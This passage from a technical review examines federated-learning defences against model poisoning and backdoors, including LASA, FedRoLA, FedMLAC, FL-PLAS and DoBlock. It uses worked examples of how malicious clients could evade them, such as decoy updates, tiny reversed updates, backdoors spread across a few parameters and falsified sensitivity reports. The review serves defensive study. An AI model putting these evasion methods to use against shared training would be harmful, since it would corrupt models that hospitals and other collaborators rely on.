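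These scores are somewhat optimistic, since each averages the highest accuracy reached in three runs. The first four data sets were also split evenly at random, so honest clients differed only by chance. In FEMNIST and Shakespeare, the clients are naturally uneven because each holds one person's handwriting or one character's lines in a play.

Xu and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 more and more unevenly under the ByzMean attack. LASA's accuracy fell from 84.3% with the least uneven split to 56.0% with the most uneven, and SignGuard's fell from 83.3% to 51.9%. The comparison has no run without attackers, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the attack rather than the uneven data.

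### What each part of LASA contributes

A further experiment removed parts of LASA and measured average accuracy under three attacks on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST:

| Parts in use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparsification only | 71.4% |
| Length filter only | 77.9% |
| Sign filter only | 83.1% |
| Both filters | 86.2% |
| Both filters and sparsification | 86.3% |

The two filters complement each other. On FEMNIST, the length filter alone reached 84.3% accuracy against large random noise but only 40.5% against Min-Max, an attack that keeps its updates about as close to honest ones as honest ones normally are to each other. The sign filter alone reached 68.4% against the noise and 84.3% against Min-Max. Sparsification added almost nothing. Dropping between 10% and 70% of the values made little difference, and even dropping 99% lowered accuracy by only about 3 points on FEMNIST and 6 on Shakespeare.

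The experiment does not test the same two filters on the whole model, so it can't show how much filtering layer by layer matters. SignGuard is the closest comparison, but it also differs from LASA in other ways.

The proof doesn't settle this question either. Let $C$ be the greatest length of an honest update, $C_m$ the greatest length of a malicious update that passes the filter, $\nu$ the random variation in training and $\zeta$ the difference between honest clients' data. With $M$ malicious clients out of $K$, Xu and colleagues show that the expected squared distance between LASA's result and the honest average is at most

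$$2c\left(1+\frac{M}{K-2M}\right)\left(2\nu+\zeta+2C_m^2+2C^2\right)+b\,C^2$$

where $c$ and $b$ limit the fractions of an update's squared length that sparsification keeps and removes. If the server keeps everything, $c=1$ and $b=0$, and the bound is at least $4C^2$. If it sets every value to zero, $c=0$ and $b=1$, and the bound is $C^2$. The guarantee is therefore best when the server throws away all the updates, which means it is too loose to show that filtering helps.

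LASA can also drop honest clients. With both limits set to 1, as on CIFAR-10, it would drop about half of them in each layer when nobody attacks, if their scores followed a bell curve and the two measures were unrelated. In the test without attackers, accuracy was only 0.7 points lower than with plain averaging, probably because clients with random samples of the same data can easily replace each other. If LASA dropped a hospital with the only scanner of its kind, no other client could replace it.

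### FedRoLA: voting across layers

FedRoLA, an earlier defence from 2024, uses the layers to decide which clients are malicious. Yan, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation*. The server uses cosine similarity to score every client in each layer, and treats high scores as suspicious because malicious clients tended to score higher than honest ones. This makes sense if the attackers coordinate and send nearly the same update.

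In each layer, the server flags clients with a score of at least 0.9. If there are none, it lowers the threshold in steps of 0.1 until it finds some or the threshold reaches zero. It ignores the layer if this would flag half or more of the clients. The server then counts the flags as votes. It first looks for clients flagged in every selected layer, and if there are none, it lowers the required number of flags by one at a time until it finds some.

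The vote can miss an attack on a single layer. Suppose the server flags an honest client in three layers and an attacker only in the classifier. The vote stops at three flags, so only the honest client counts as malicious. FedRoLA reduces the effect of such mistakes by keeping a tally for each client over time and giving less influence to clients it flags often, but an attacker that changes only one layer would still benefit from the mistakes.

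Yan and colleagues tested FedRoLA against five untargeted attacks on five data sets with uneven labels. In each round, the server picked 32 clients at random from 128, of which 32 were malicious. FedRoLA caught 92.8% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 6.4% of honest ones, compared with averages of 67.3% and 33.4% for existing defences. The gain in accuracy was smaller. On CIFAR-10, the better of FedRoLA's two versions reached 60.4% to 61.0%, while FLTrust, which needs trusted data on the server, reached 59.1% to 60.0%.

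This method might misclassify clients from the same domain as a coordinated attack. This could happen if five of 20 clients train on sketches and send similar updates for some layer, while updates from the other 15 vary more. The experiments did not test this.

### Measuring distance from a mean that outliers can move

Bai, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *FedMLAC*, use a simpler filter for audio classification. Each client trains its own model together with a small shared one, and only the shared one goes to the server. For every layer $l$, the server calculates the plain mean of the client models and each client's distance from it:

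$$\bar w^{\,l}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}w_k^{\,l},\qquad \delta_k^{\,l}=\|w_k^{\,l}-\bar w^{\,l}\|$$

It then drops a fixed fraction of clients with the greatest distances and a fixed fraction with the smallest, and averages the rest, weighted by data size. Dropping the nearest clients could help against attacks such as LIE, whose updates stay close to the mean. But the nearest clients are also the most typical, so this step removes honest clients too.

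The mean includes the outliers, so they shift the point from which the server measures distance. If nine honest clients agree and a tenth client is 100 away from them, the mean is 10 away from the honest clients and 90 away from the tenth, so the server still drops the right one. More generally, if all honest clients agree and all attackers send the same thing, the attackers are farther from the mean whenever they are in the minority.

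The method becomes less reliable when honest clients differ. Suppose a layer has one parameter. Seven honest clients send 0, an honest client from a rare domain sends −5, and two attackers send 6. The mean is 0.7, so the rare client is 5.7 away and the attackers are 5.3 away. A server that drops the two clients farthest from the mean removes the rare client and only one attacker. The remaining clients average 0.75, which is farther from the honest average of about −0.6 than the original mean was. If the server measured distance from the median, 0, it would drop both attackers.

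A decoy works even better here than against LASA. If eight honest clients send 0, one attacker sends 50 and another sends 1,000, the mean is 105. The honest clients are 105 away from it, but the attacker that sends 50 is only 55 away, so it looks like the most typical client. FedMLAC also drops the clients nearest the mean, which happens to remove this attacker. But if two attackers sent 50 and the server dropped only the nearest and the farthest client, one of the two would remain in the average.

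The paper's convergence theorem doesn't rule this out. It assumes that every client left after pruning is within a fixed distance of the mean. Pruning is supposed to achieve this, so the theorem cannot show that pruning works. The mean also includes the attackers, so a client can be close to it and still be far from the honest clients.

FedMLAC was more accurate than federated averaging on all four audio collections, for example 84.6% vs. 80.2% on spoken commands. Its training method also differs, so the gain doesn't show that the filter helps. Bai and colleagues also report that it was more robust to noisy data than the methods they compared it with.

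### Layer-wise weights instead of filters

A server can also keep every client and give each one a different weight in each layer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Federated Deepfake Speech Detection Method Based on Layer-Wise Center-Guided Weighting Aggregation*, make a client's weight in each layer inversely proportional to its distance from the layer's mean:

$$a_k^{\,l}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\|w_k^{\,l}-\bar w^{\,l}\|+\epsilon}$$

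where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They expect this to reduce the influence of anomalous clients without a separate outlier test.

This weighting reduces an outlying client's influence but does not cap it. If nine of ten clients agree and the tenth is at distance $D$ from them, the nine are $0.1D$ from the mean and the tenth is $0.9D$ from it. The tenth then gets about 1.2% of the weight, however large $D$ is, instead of the 10% it would get in a plain average. To move the layer by 5, it has to be about 410 away from the others instead of 50.

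The experiments involved no attackers and only two clients. One had 25,380 training recordings of speech generated with older techniques, and the other had 740,747 generated with newer ones. Two points are always equally far from their midpoint, so both clients had a weight of one half in every layer and every round, which made the method the same as a plain average with equal weights.

Its results were nevertheless much better than those of a standard method, FedProx. On the smaller collection, its equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common) was 0.6%, compared with 4.0% for FedProx. If FedProx weighted clients by data size, as is usual, the smaller client had only 3.3% of the weight. Raising this to 50% would explain the improvement, even if combining the model layer by layer had no effect.

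Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *FedAWA*, let the server search for the weights. FedAWA is designed for clients with differing data, not for attacks, and gives more weight to clients whose updates are close to the combined update. One version does this for the whole model and another, FedAWA-L, finds separate weights for each layer. For whole updates $u_k$, the main part of the objective is to minimise

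$$\sum_k a_k\,\Big\|u_k-\sum_j a_j u_j\Big\|$$

with weights that add up to one. Taken literally, this has a trivial solution. If one client gets all the weight, the combined update equals that client's update and the sum is zero. The full objective also keeps the new global model close to the old one, so the ideal client would be one that returned the global model unchanged. The search starts from weights based on data size and may never get that far, but the objective clearly gives an advantage to clients that contribute little.

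### The Domain Shift Eraser

The method in *Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser* divides each layer into two parts and aggregates them by different rules. The large part extracts features that should be useful in every domain. The small part then applies computationally light filters to those features to remove the client's own style. In a convolutional layer with 64 output channels and filters 5 pixels wide, the large part has 94 times as many parameters as the small one. During training, clients also keep the mean and variance of the adjusted features close to the global values, so that the next layer receives similar inputs for images from different domains.

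Clients send both parts to the server, unlike in methods where they keep some layers to themselves. The server gives each client a different weighted average of all the small parts, with more weight on those similar to that client's own.

For the large parts and the final classifier, the server looks for an update that suits every client. In each layer, it does the following:

1. It divides each client's update $u_k$ by its length to get a direction $d_k$ of length 1.
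2. It finds the weights $a_k$ for which the combined direction $\sum_k a_k d_k$ is as short as possible.
3. It multiplies this combined direction by the average length of the original updates.

The formula includes no limits on the weights, but without limits the solution would be to set them all to zero. The multiple-gradient method it is based on requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. With these limits, the combined update never points against any client's own update, which prevents a large domain from overriding a small one.

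So the method normalises updates only to choose the direction, and the last step uses their original lengths. The next table shows the result when nine honest clients send the same update of length 1 and the tenth sends something else. Each cell gives the movement in the honest clients' direction, then the movement at right angles to it.

| Tenth client's update | Plain average | Domain Shift Eraser |
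|---|---|---|
| Length 1, right angle | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Length 0.001, right angle | 0.9 / 0.0001 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Length 1,001, right angle | 0.9 / 100.1 | 50.5 / 50.5 |
| Length 0.001, reversed | 0.9 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Length 1,001, reversed | −99.2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A very large update can still move the layer as far as the attacker likes, because it raises the average length. It also enlarges the honest clients' part of the step, from 0.9 to 50.5, and steps that long could ruin the model too. The rule is better than averaging in one respect, since a reversed update cannot push the layer backwards. But a reversed update can still stop all progress, even with a length of only 0.001, which is too small for a cap on length to catch.

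An honest client can have a similar effect if the global model already fits its data well. The client's update may then be tiny and mostly random noise, but the rule gives it as much influence as a full-sized update. If the update is exactly zero, the division in the first step produces "not a number" unless the software checks for zero.

One client out of ten gets half of the weight in the extreme case where the nine honest clients agree completely. If the cosine similarity between any two of the honest updates is 0.5, a tenth update at right angles to all of them gets 36%. If all ten updates are at right angles to each other, it gets 10%. The more the honest clients agree, the more weight an outsider gets. This helps an honest client from a rare domain, but it could also help an attacker. A backdoor may involve parameters that honest training hardly changes, and an update that mainly changes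 those would be nearly at right angles to the others.

Other parts of the method have no protection against large values. The server takes a plain average of some of the recorded feature means and variances, so a single client can distort them for everyone. The small parts are also vulnerable because the server ignores their length when comparing them but not when averaging them. All clients start with the same small parts, so if one of four clients multiplied its own by 1,000 in the first round, the server would still find them almost identical to the others, and everyone's would become about 250 times as large.

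The experiments had no malicious clients and only four or six clients in total, one per domain. Average accuracy rose from 72.1% with federated averaging to 82.2% on PACS, from 86.3% to 91.6% on Office-Caltech, and from 67.5% to 74.5% on ten classes from DomainNet. Most of the gain on PACS came from splitting the layers, since the split network reached 80.7% without the special rules. Removing only the minimum-norm rule lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on PACS, 3.0 on Office-Caltech and 1.3 on DomainNet. The Office-Caltech figure is less certain because a single test image changes the accuracy on its smallest domain by about 6 points. According to the appendix to *Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser*, that domain has 157 images, and a tenth of them are for testing.

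### Backdoors in a few parameters

Filtering each layer separately is most useful when an attack makes one layer stand out. A backdoor concentrated in a few layers might do this, but the attacker can also limit how much it changes each one. If the filter allows a deviation of 1 in each of 16 similar layers, the total deviation can reach 4 in Euclidean distance. Stricter limits would exclude more honest clients. If each layer's filter wrongly drops an honest client 5% of the time, independently of the other layers, then in each round about 56% of honest clients lose at least one layer.

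An outlier can also go unnoticed within a layer. In the word-prediction model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked, most parameters belonged to individual words. Suppose an honest client changes the parameters of 500 words by a length of 0.1 each. Its update to this layer then has length 2.24. If an attacker changes one of those words by 0.6 and the rest by 0.1, its update has length 2.31, which is only about 3% longer, although one word has changed six times as much as usual. This is the same problem as in the first example, on a smaller scale, and the share of positive values would hardly reveal it.

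LASA and FedRoLA have not been shown to stop backdoors. Both papers focus on untargeted attacks and measure overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

### Layers that honestly differ, and layers that don't fit together

Some layers differ between domains even if every client is honest. Yu and colleagues note that the later layers of a speech model are more sensitive to the particular data set. Early layers can differ too, for example if one hospital's scanner produces images with unusual contrast. LASA, FedRoLA and FedMLAC compare each client with all the others, not just with those from its own domain, so they may exclude a client from a rare domain from the layers where its data matter most.

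The earlier two-parameter example shows how this could happen. Eight clients send (1, 0), an honest client from a rare domain sends (1, 4), and an attacker sends (1, −1). If each parameter is a separate layer, the lengths in the second layer are 0 for the common clients, 4 for the rare client and 1 for the attacker. LASA's length scores are 3.3 for the rare client and 0.8 for the attacker. The length filter alone would drop the rare client from that layer and keep the attacker, and the second parameter would move to −0.11, the same wrong result as Multi-Krum. The only improvement over Multi-Krum is that the rare client still contributes to the first layer.

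Dropping different clients from different layers can also produce a model whose layers don't fit together. For example, a network might have two layers that each multiply their input by one number. If one client has 2 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second, and another has 0.5 and 2, both networks return their input unchanged. But if the server combines the first layer from one client with the second layer from the other, the new network multiplies its input by 4 or 0.25, depending on which client supplies the first layer. Plain averaging also causes an error, though a smaller one than the factor of 4. It gives 1.25 in each layer, so the network multiplies its input by about 1.56.

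Real clients start each round from the same model, so their layers have less opportunity to drift apart. LASA's accuracy without an attack also suggests that the mismatch is small when clients have similar data, but it could be larger when domains differ and clients train for a long time between rounds. Yu and colleagues point out that models trained on different data may come to represent similar inputs differently in the same layer. If the server keeps the sketch clients' early layers but drops their later ones, the remaining later layers come from clients that never trained on features from sketches.

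## Keeping part of the model on the client

In partial aggregation, the server averages some parts of the model and the clients keep the rest, so the server doesn't have to filter the parts it never receives. In the earlier example with ten clients, two attackers could reverse everyone's progress on the classifier while training the rest of the network honestly. If every client keeps its own classifier, a malicious classifier affects only the client that trained it.

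Researchers first used partial aggregation with honest clients, to stop averaging from overwriting what each client had learned about its own data. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) found that two such methods resisted backdoors much better than methods that share the full model. The two were FedBN, which keeps the batch-normalisation layers private, and FedRep, which keeps the classifier private. The study attributes FedRep's robustness to the private classifier.

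### FL-PLAS: sharing only the feature extractor

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division as a defence. Each client trains the whole network but uploads only the feature extractor. The server averages the extractors, weighted by data size, and sends the result back to the clients, which each combine it with their own classifier. The server doesn't evaluate the updates, so it needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

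The reasoning comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored network on MNIST, then swapped their parts. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then the share of images with the trigger that received the attacker's label:

| | Clean extractor | Backdoored extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean classifier | 99% / 10% | 99% / 10% |
| Backdoored classifier | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |

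The 10% matches the score expected from a model that ignores the trigger, since about a tenth of the images already belong to the attacker's class. The trigger therefore worked only with the backdoored classifier. Each extractor turns the trigger into some pattern of features, but a classifier has to learn from poisoned labels to link that pattern to the attacker's class.

However, the attacker in this test trained the whole network, so the backdoor could form in the extractor, the classifier or both. The test doesn't rule out an attack by someone who knows about the defence, freezes a clean classifier and trains only the extractor on poisoned images. The extractor would then have to give an image with the trigger the features of a 0, for example, and an honest client's classifier might also classify it as a 0.

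The main experiments had 100 clients with uneven labels, 30 of them in each round. Malicious clients poisoned 30% of their data. These are the results with 90% malicious clients, measured on the honest clients' models for FL-PLAS and again giving accuracy followed by backdoor success:

| Data and attack | Plain average | FLTrust | FL-PLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, added trigger | 97% / 100% | 95% / 10% | 94% / 10% |
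| CIFAR-10, added trigger | 65% / 35% | 79% / 11% | 76% / 5% |
| CIFAR-100, added trigger | 34% / 49% | 45% / 1% | 47% / 1% |
| CIFAR-10, green cars labelled as birds | 76% / 46% | 73% / 1% | 77% / 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rare aircraft labelled as trucks | 69% / 84% | 71% / 85% | 75% / 47% |

Rules that rely on an honest majority can't be expected to work here. FL-PLAS did about as well as FLTrust without needing clean data on the server. It lost some accuracy on MNIST because two of the network's only four layers stayed private, which left little to share.

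The exception is the rare aircraft, which all face southwest. Honest clients have very few images like these, so their classifiers get little training in recognising them. An extractor trained mostly by attackers can probably cause an honest client's classifier to label these aircraft as trucks, and the swap test does not rule this out.

The result also depends on where the network is split. With a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10, sharing 12 layers instead of 11 raised accuracy from 78.1% to 78.5%, but it also raised backdoor success from 10.9% to 36.9%. If the 13th layer is the classifier, as the label in the paper suggests, keeping only the classifier private was not enough to block the backdoor. The paper also reports zero backdoor success when all 13 layers are shared, even in the attackers' own models, which doesn't fit the trend and may be an error.

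The attack in the same experiment seems to have been fairly weak. With 11 shared layers, the trigger worked only 46.3% of the time even in the attackers' own models, so some of the apparent protection may come from those models not having fully learned the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work defences against model poisoning, in which attackers manipulate the parameters directly.

### A backdoor that survived private classifiers

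*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports much less protection. Its four clients hold simulated sensor data from aircraft engines and train a network to predict how long an engine will last and whether it is close to failure. One malicious client uses an unusually low temperature reading at the end of the sensor record as a trigger and labels records that contain it as healthy.

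Under federated averaging, the trigger made the model classify 95% of the failing engines as healthy. With FedRep, which gave each client private output layers, the trigger still worked 63% of the time on honest clients, though the rate varied widely over five runs. Mitra and colleagues conclude that private layers alone offer no protection. The drop from 95% may mean they offer a little, but a 63% success rate is still too high for aircraft safety.

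The choice of trigger could explain the difference from FL-PLAS. Honest clients' classifiers don't associate a white plus sign in the corner of a photo with any class, but they have learned that a cool engine is less likely to be failing. The attacker only has to make the shared layers exaggerate a signal that already moves those classifiers toward the prediction it wants. When Mitra and colleagues used Krum to choose the shared layers, the attack's success rate fell to 2.8%, so most of the protection came from Krum's filtering.

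### How DoBlock works

DoBlock, the method by Tan and colleagues that had the lowest attack success rates in the four-domain comparison, keeps the entire main network private. Clients share only a small module, called a domain infuser, that changes an image's style before the main network classifies it:

1. A convolutional layer picks out simple patterns such as edges and textures.
2. A domain classifier uses these patterns to estimate which domain the image comes from.
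3. A second convolutional layer processes the patterns further.
4. The module scales and shifts the result according to the estimated domain.

The last step is

$$\tilde{x}=\gamma\odot h(x)+\beta$$

where $h(x)$ is the output of the second convolutional layer, $\odot$ stands for multiplication channel by channel, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on the domain estimate. The output $\tilde{x}$ has the same size as the original image, so the main network can process it in the same way.

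Each round of local training has two phases. In the first, the client freezes its main network $f$ and trains the infuser to reduce

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde{x}),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,k)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$ (set to 1 in the tests), measures how far the domain estimate $q$ is from the client's actual domain $k$. In the second phase, the client freezes the infuser and trains the main network on the original images, adding the restyled versions about half the time. It then uploads the infuser, and the server averages the infusers, weighted by data size.

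Tan and colleagues motivate this design by testing what makes a backdoor attack succeed. Under federated averaging, poisoned images with a trigger but correct labels gave an attack success rate of 1.4% on Digits and 3.8% on PACS. Wrong labels without a trigger gave 10.2% and 22.0%. Only the two together made the attack succeed nearly every time. The attack therefore depends on a link between trigger and label, and in DoBlock the part of the model that assigns labels never leaves the client.

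The protection held even when only one of the five clients in each domain was honest, so that attackers supplied 80% of the infusers in the average. The attack success rate was 0.9% on Digits and 2.0% on PACS.

### Whether the shared module can learn a trigger

The infuser can learn a link between trigger and label, although Tan and colleagues claim it can't because it is simple and deals with style rather than classes. The label $y$ appears in its training objective, and the main network is frozen while the infuser trains, so the infuser can reduce the classification error only by changing the image. If a malicious client labels all images with a trigger as 0, its infuser learns to turn them into images that the main network classifies as 0.

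This pressure is probably weak if the attacker follows the normal procedure. The attacker's main network learns the backdoor from the same poisoned data and soon classifies images with the trigger as 0 by itself. The classification error is then small, so the infuser has little left to learn. A clever attacker would instead train the infuser in front of a main network with no backdoor, so the infuser alone would have to cause the misclassification.

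It is less clear whether such a small module could do this. Its convolutional layers have only as many channels as the image, which limits what they can represent. But the domain classifier could learn to give a particular domain estimate when the trigger is present, and this estimate determines $\beta$. If $\beta$ can vary by pixel, the infuser could add a faint 0 to every image with the trigger. If $\beta$ is one number per channel, it can only change the overall brightness or colour, and the attack would be much harder.

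A harmful infuser would also have to work with networks that the attacker has never seen. That may not be hard, since all clients in a domain learn the same classes from similar images. Honest clients also wouldn't train their networks to resist the change, because they have no images with the trigger.

The eight attacks in the paper are general backdoor attacks from earlier work. They include model replacement, but none of them trains an infuser to carry the backdoor through a clean network. Until someone tests an attack that does, the low success rates are only weak evidence that the infuser cannot carry a backdoor, though they are good evidence that the defense works against existing attacks.

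### Is it better than training alone?

A client that trains alone is completely protected from other clients, so a low attack success rate isn't enough to justify partial aggregation. The client must also get a better model than it could have trained by itself.

The main comparison in the DoBlock paper has no such baseline. Tan and colleagues test versions of the infuser without the domain classifier or the scaling and shifting, but they never remove the whole infuser. With both parts removed, DoBlock still reached 87.4% accuracy on Digits and 90.5% on PACS, compared with 90.2% and 92.3% for the complete method. The paper refers to appendices for further comparisons, but its main text gives no accuracy for clients that train alone, so the gain from collaboration remains unknown. The FL-PLAS experiments also lack this baseline.

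DoBlock's advantage over federated averaging doesn't settle the matter, because averaging across domains can be worse than training alone. Pang, Ni and Zhong (2026), in *Decoupling Shared and Personalized Knowledge*, measured this directly. Each of their clients had its own domain and only 100 to 1,000 labelled images. FedPer divides the network in the same way as FL-PLAS, and pFedDB is their own method:

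| Data | Alone | FedAvg | FedPer | pFedDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, four collections | 80.7% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 83.4% |
| Digits, five collections | 82.6% | 82.7% | 80.5% | 86.8% |
| Office-Caltech | 65.1% | 62.7% | – | 73.4% |
| DomainNet | 42.8% | 41.5% | – | 50.3% |

FedPer was worse on average than no collaboration. On house numbers, for example, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 59.7%. A private classifier can't make up for a shared extractor that works poorly on the client's images. FL-PLAS could have this problem too, since its tests varied the labels but not the domains. DoBlock may do better because it shares so little, but for the same reason its clients may not learn much from each other.

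In pFedDB, each client first trains a complete model alone, then copies its early layers into two parallel branches. The client keeps one branch private and shares the other for averaging. For every image, it adds the outputs of the two branches and passes the sum to private later layers. pFedDB was more accurate than training alone in all 19 domains, so collaboration can help even when domains differ a lot.

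Pang and colleagues designed the method for honest clients, and the private branch doesn't make it safe against attackers. If the private branch outputs 2 for some feature and a corrupted shared branch outputs 1,000, the later layers receive the sum, 1,002. But each client trained a complete model before joining and could go back to it if the shared branch made its results worse.

Mitra and colleagues found that training alone gave an average error of 17.9 flight cycles in predicted engine life, compared with 18.0 for federated averaging and 15.0 for FedRep. The benefit seems to have been uneven. The error fell from about 15.0 to 14.7 for engines with one type of fault and from about 18.0 to 15.4 for engines with two. The shared layers that produced this improvement also carried the backdoor to honest clients.

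### Where to split the model

Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsoy (2026), in *PLayer-FL*, choose the split by estimating how well each layer tolerates averaging. After one pass through its data, each client calculates a value called federation sensitivity for every layer $l$:

$$F_l=\sum_{k=1}^{l}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{p=1}^{n_k}(\theta_p\,g_p)^2$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of parameters in layer $k$, $\theta_p$ is the value of a parameter, and $g_p$ is the gradient of the client's error with respect to it. The product $\theta_p g_p$ estimates how much the error would change if the parameter were set to zero. If the products are small, the layer can probably tolerate the changes from averaging. Dividing by $n_k$ stops large layers from dominating.

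The server adds up the clients' values layer by layer and looks for the first large jump in the running total. Suppose four layers contribute 1, 1, 2 and 40. The running totals are 1, 2, 4 and 44, which grow by factors of 2, 2 and 11. With a threshold of 5, the clients share the first three layers and keep the fourth local.

In all four image networks, this rule put the split where the convolutional layers end, which is where many researchers would have put it anyway. The measure may be more useful for networks with a less obvious boundary. In a network of four fully connected layers for data on heart patients, the rule put the split after the second layer, so only the first two were shared.

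Elhussein and colleagues tested the method on seven data sets. The first three columns of results give the macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall and counts every class equally. The last gives the share of clients that did better than both training alone and federated averaging:

| Data set | Alone | FedAvg | PLayer-FL | Clients better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.9 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 100% |
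| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 56.9 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 67.1 | 100% |
| Skin lesions | 53.1 | 43.3 | 52.1 | 0% |
| Heart disease | 42.0 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 25% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 57.4 | 52.6 | 59.6 | 20% |
| Hospital admission notes | 58.6 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 50% |

PLayer-FL had the best average rank among twelve methods, at 2.6, while the next best had 4.1. Elhussein and colleagues claim that it always ranked in the top three, but their table puts it seventh on EMNIST.

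The skin and heart data are the most relevant because each client is a real hospital. On the skin data, PLayer-FL avoided nearly all of the harm from federated averaging, but it did not beat both alternatives at any hospital. On the heart data, it was about level with training alone. A careful split may therefore leave these hospitals little better off than if they had trained alone.

The experiments measured performance when honest clients had different data and did not test resistance to attackers. The split between shared and local layers that gives the best accuracy may also give poor security. PLayer-FL shares layers until averaging seems harmful, but in the FL-PLAS test, sharing a 12th layer slightly improved accuracy and more than tripled the backdoor's success rate.

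A malicious client could also influence the split. In the example with four layers, if it reported a sensitivity of 1,000 for every layer, the totals would become 1,001, 1,002, 1,004 and 1,044. No total would be more than about 4% above the one before, so the rule would not mark any layer as private. If the server then shared the whole network, the average would again include the backdoored classifier. The server could prevent this by fixing the split in advance or by taking the median of the clients' values for each layer.

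### What clients give up

With partial aggregation, the server has no complete model to give a new client. A new hospital in an FL-PLAS federation would receive a feature extractor but no classifier, and in DoBlock it would receive only the infuser. It would need labelled data to train the rest. It could instead borrow another hospital's classifier, but this is risky because a backdoored classifier worked well with a clean extractor in the swap test.

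Clients with little data get less help than they would from a fully shared model. A classifier with 512 input features and ten classes has 5,130 parameters, and a client with 100 images would have to train them on about ten examples per class. In DoBlock, the client would have to train the entire main network on those 100 images.

The problem is worse if the client has no images of some class. In the softmax formula from earlier, the factor for class 3 is $1-p_3$ for a picture of a 3 and $-p_3$ for any other picture. Training on a client without 3s therefore only lowers the score for that class, and its private classifier learns not to predict "3". With a shared classifier, updates from clients that have 3s would correct this. This may not matter if the client never encounters a 3, but a hospital without past cases of a rare disease may need the model to recognise the first one.

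Private classifiers have a similar effect with noisy clients. If one hospital's software labels every 3 as a 6, a private classifier keeps most of that error away from the other hospitals, but it also prevents their correct labels from repairing the first hospital's classifier. The wrong labels still influence the shared extractor because the hospital trains the extractor and classifier together.

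The server still averages the parts of the model that clients share, so the proof by Blanchard and colleagues applies to the extractor in FL-PLAS. One client can replace the extractor for everyone, and the private classifiers will then receive features they were never trained on. DoBlock's infuser has the same weakness, although DoBlock's clients could bypass it because their main networks also train on the original images. Capping or filtering the shared updates would help, but it might exclude rare domains again.

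Clients can also protect themselves by keeping some labelled data for testing and rejecting any shared part of the model that makes their results worse. In a federation of ten hospitals, this check takes little effort and would detect a ruined extractor in the first round, but it would not detect a backdoor.
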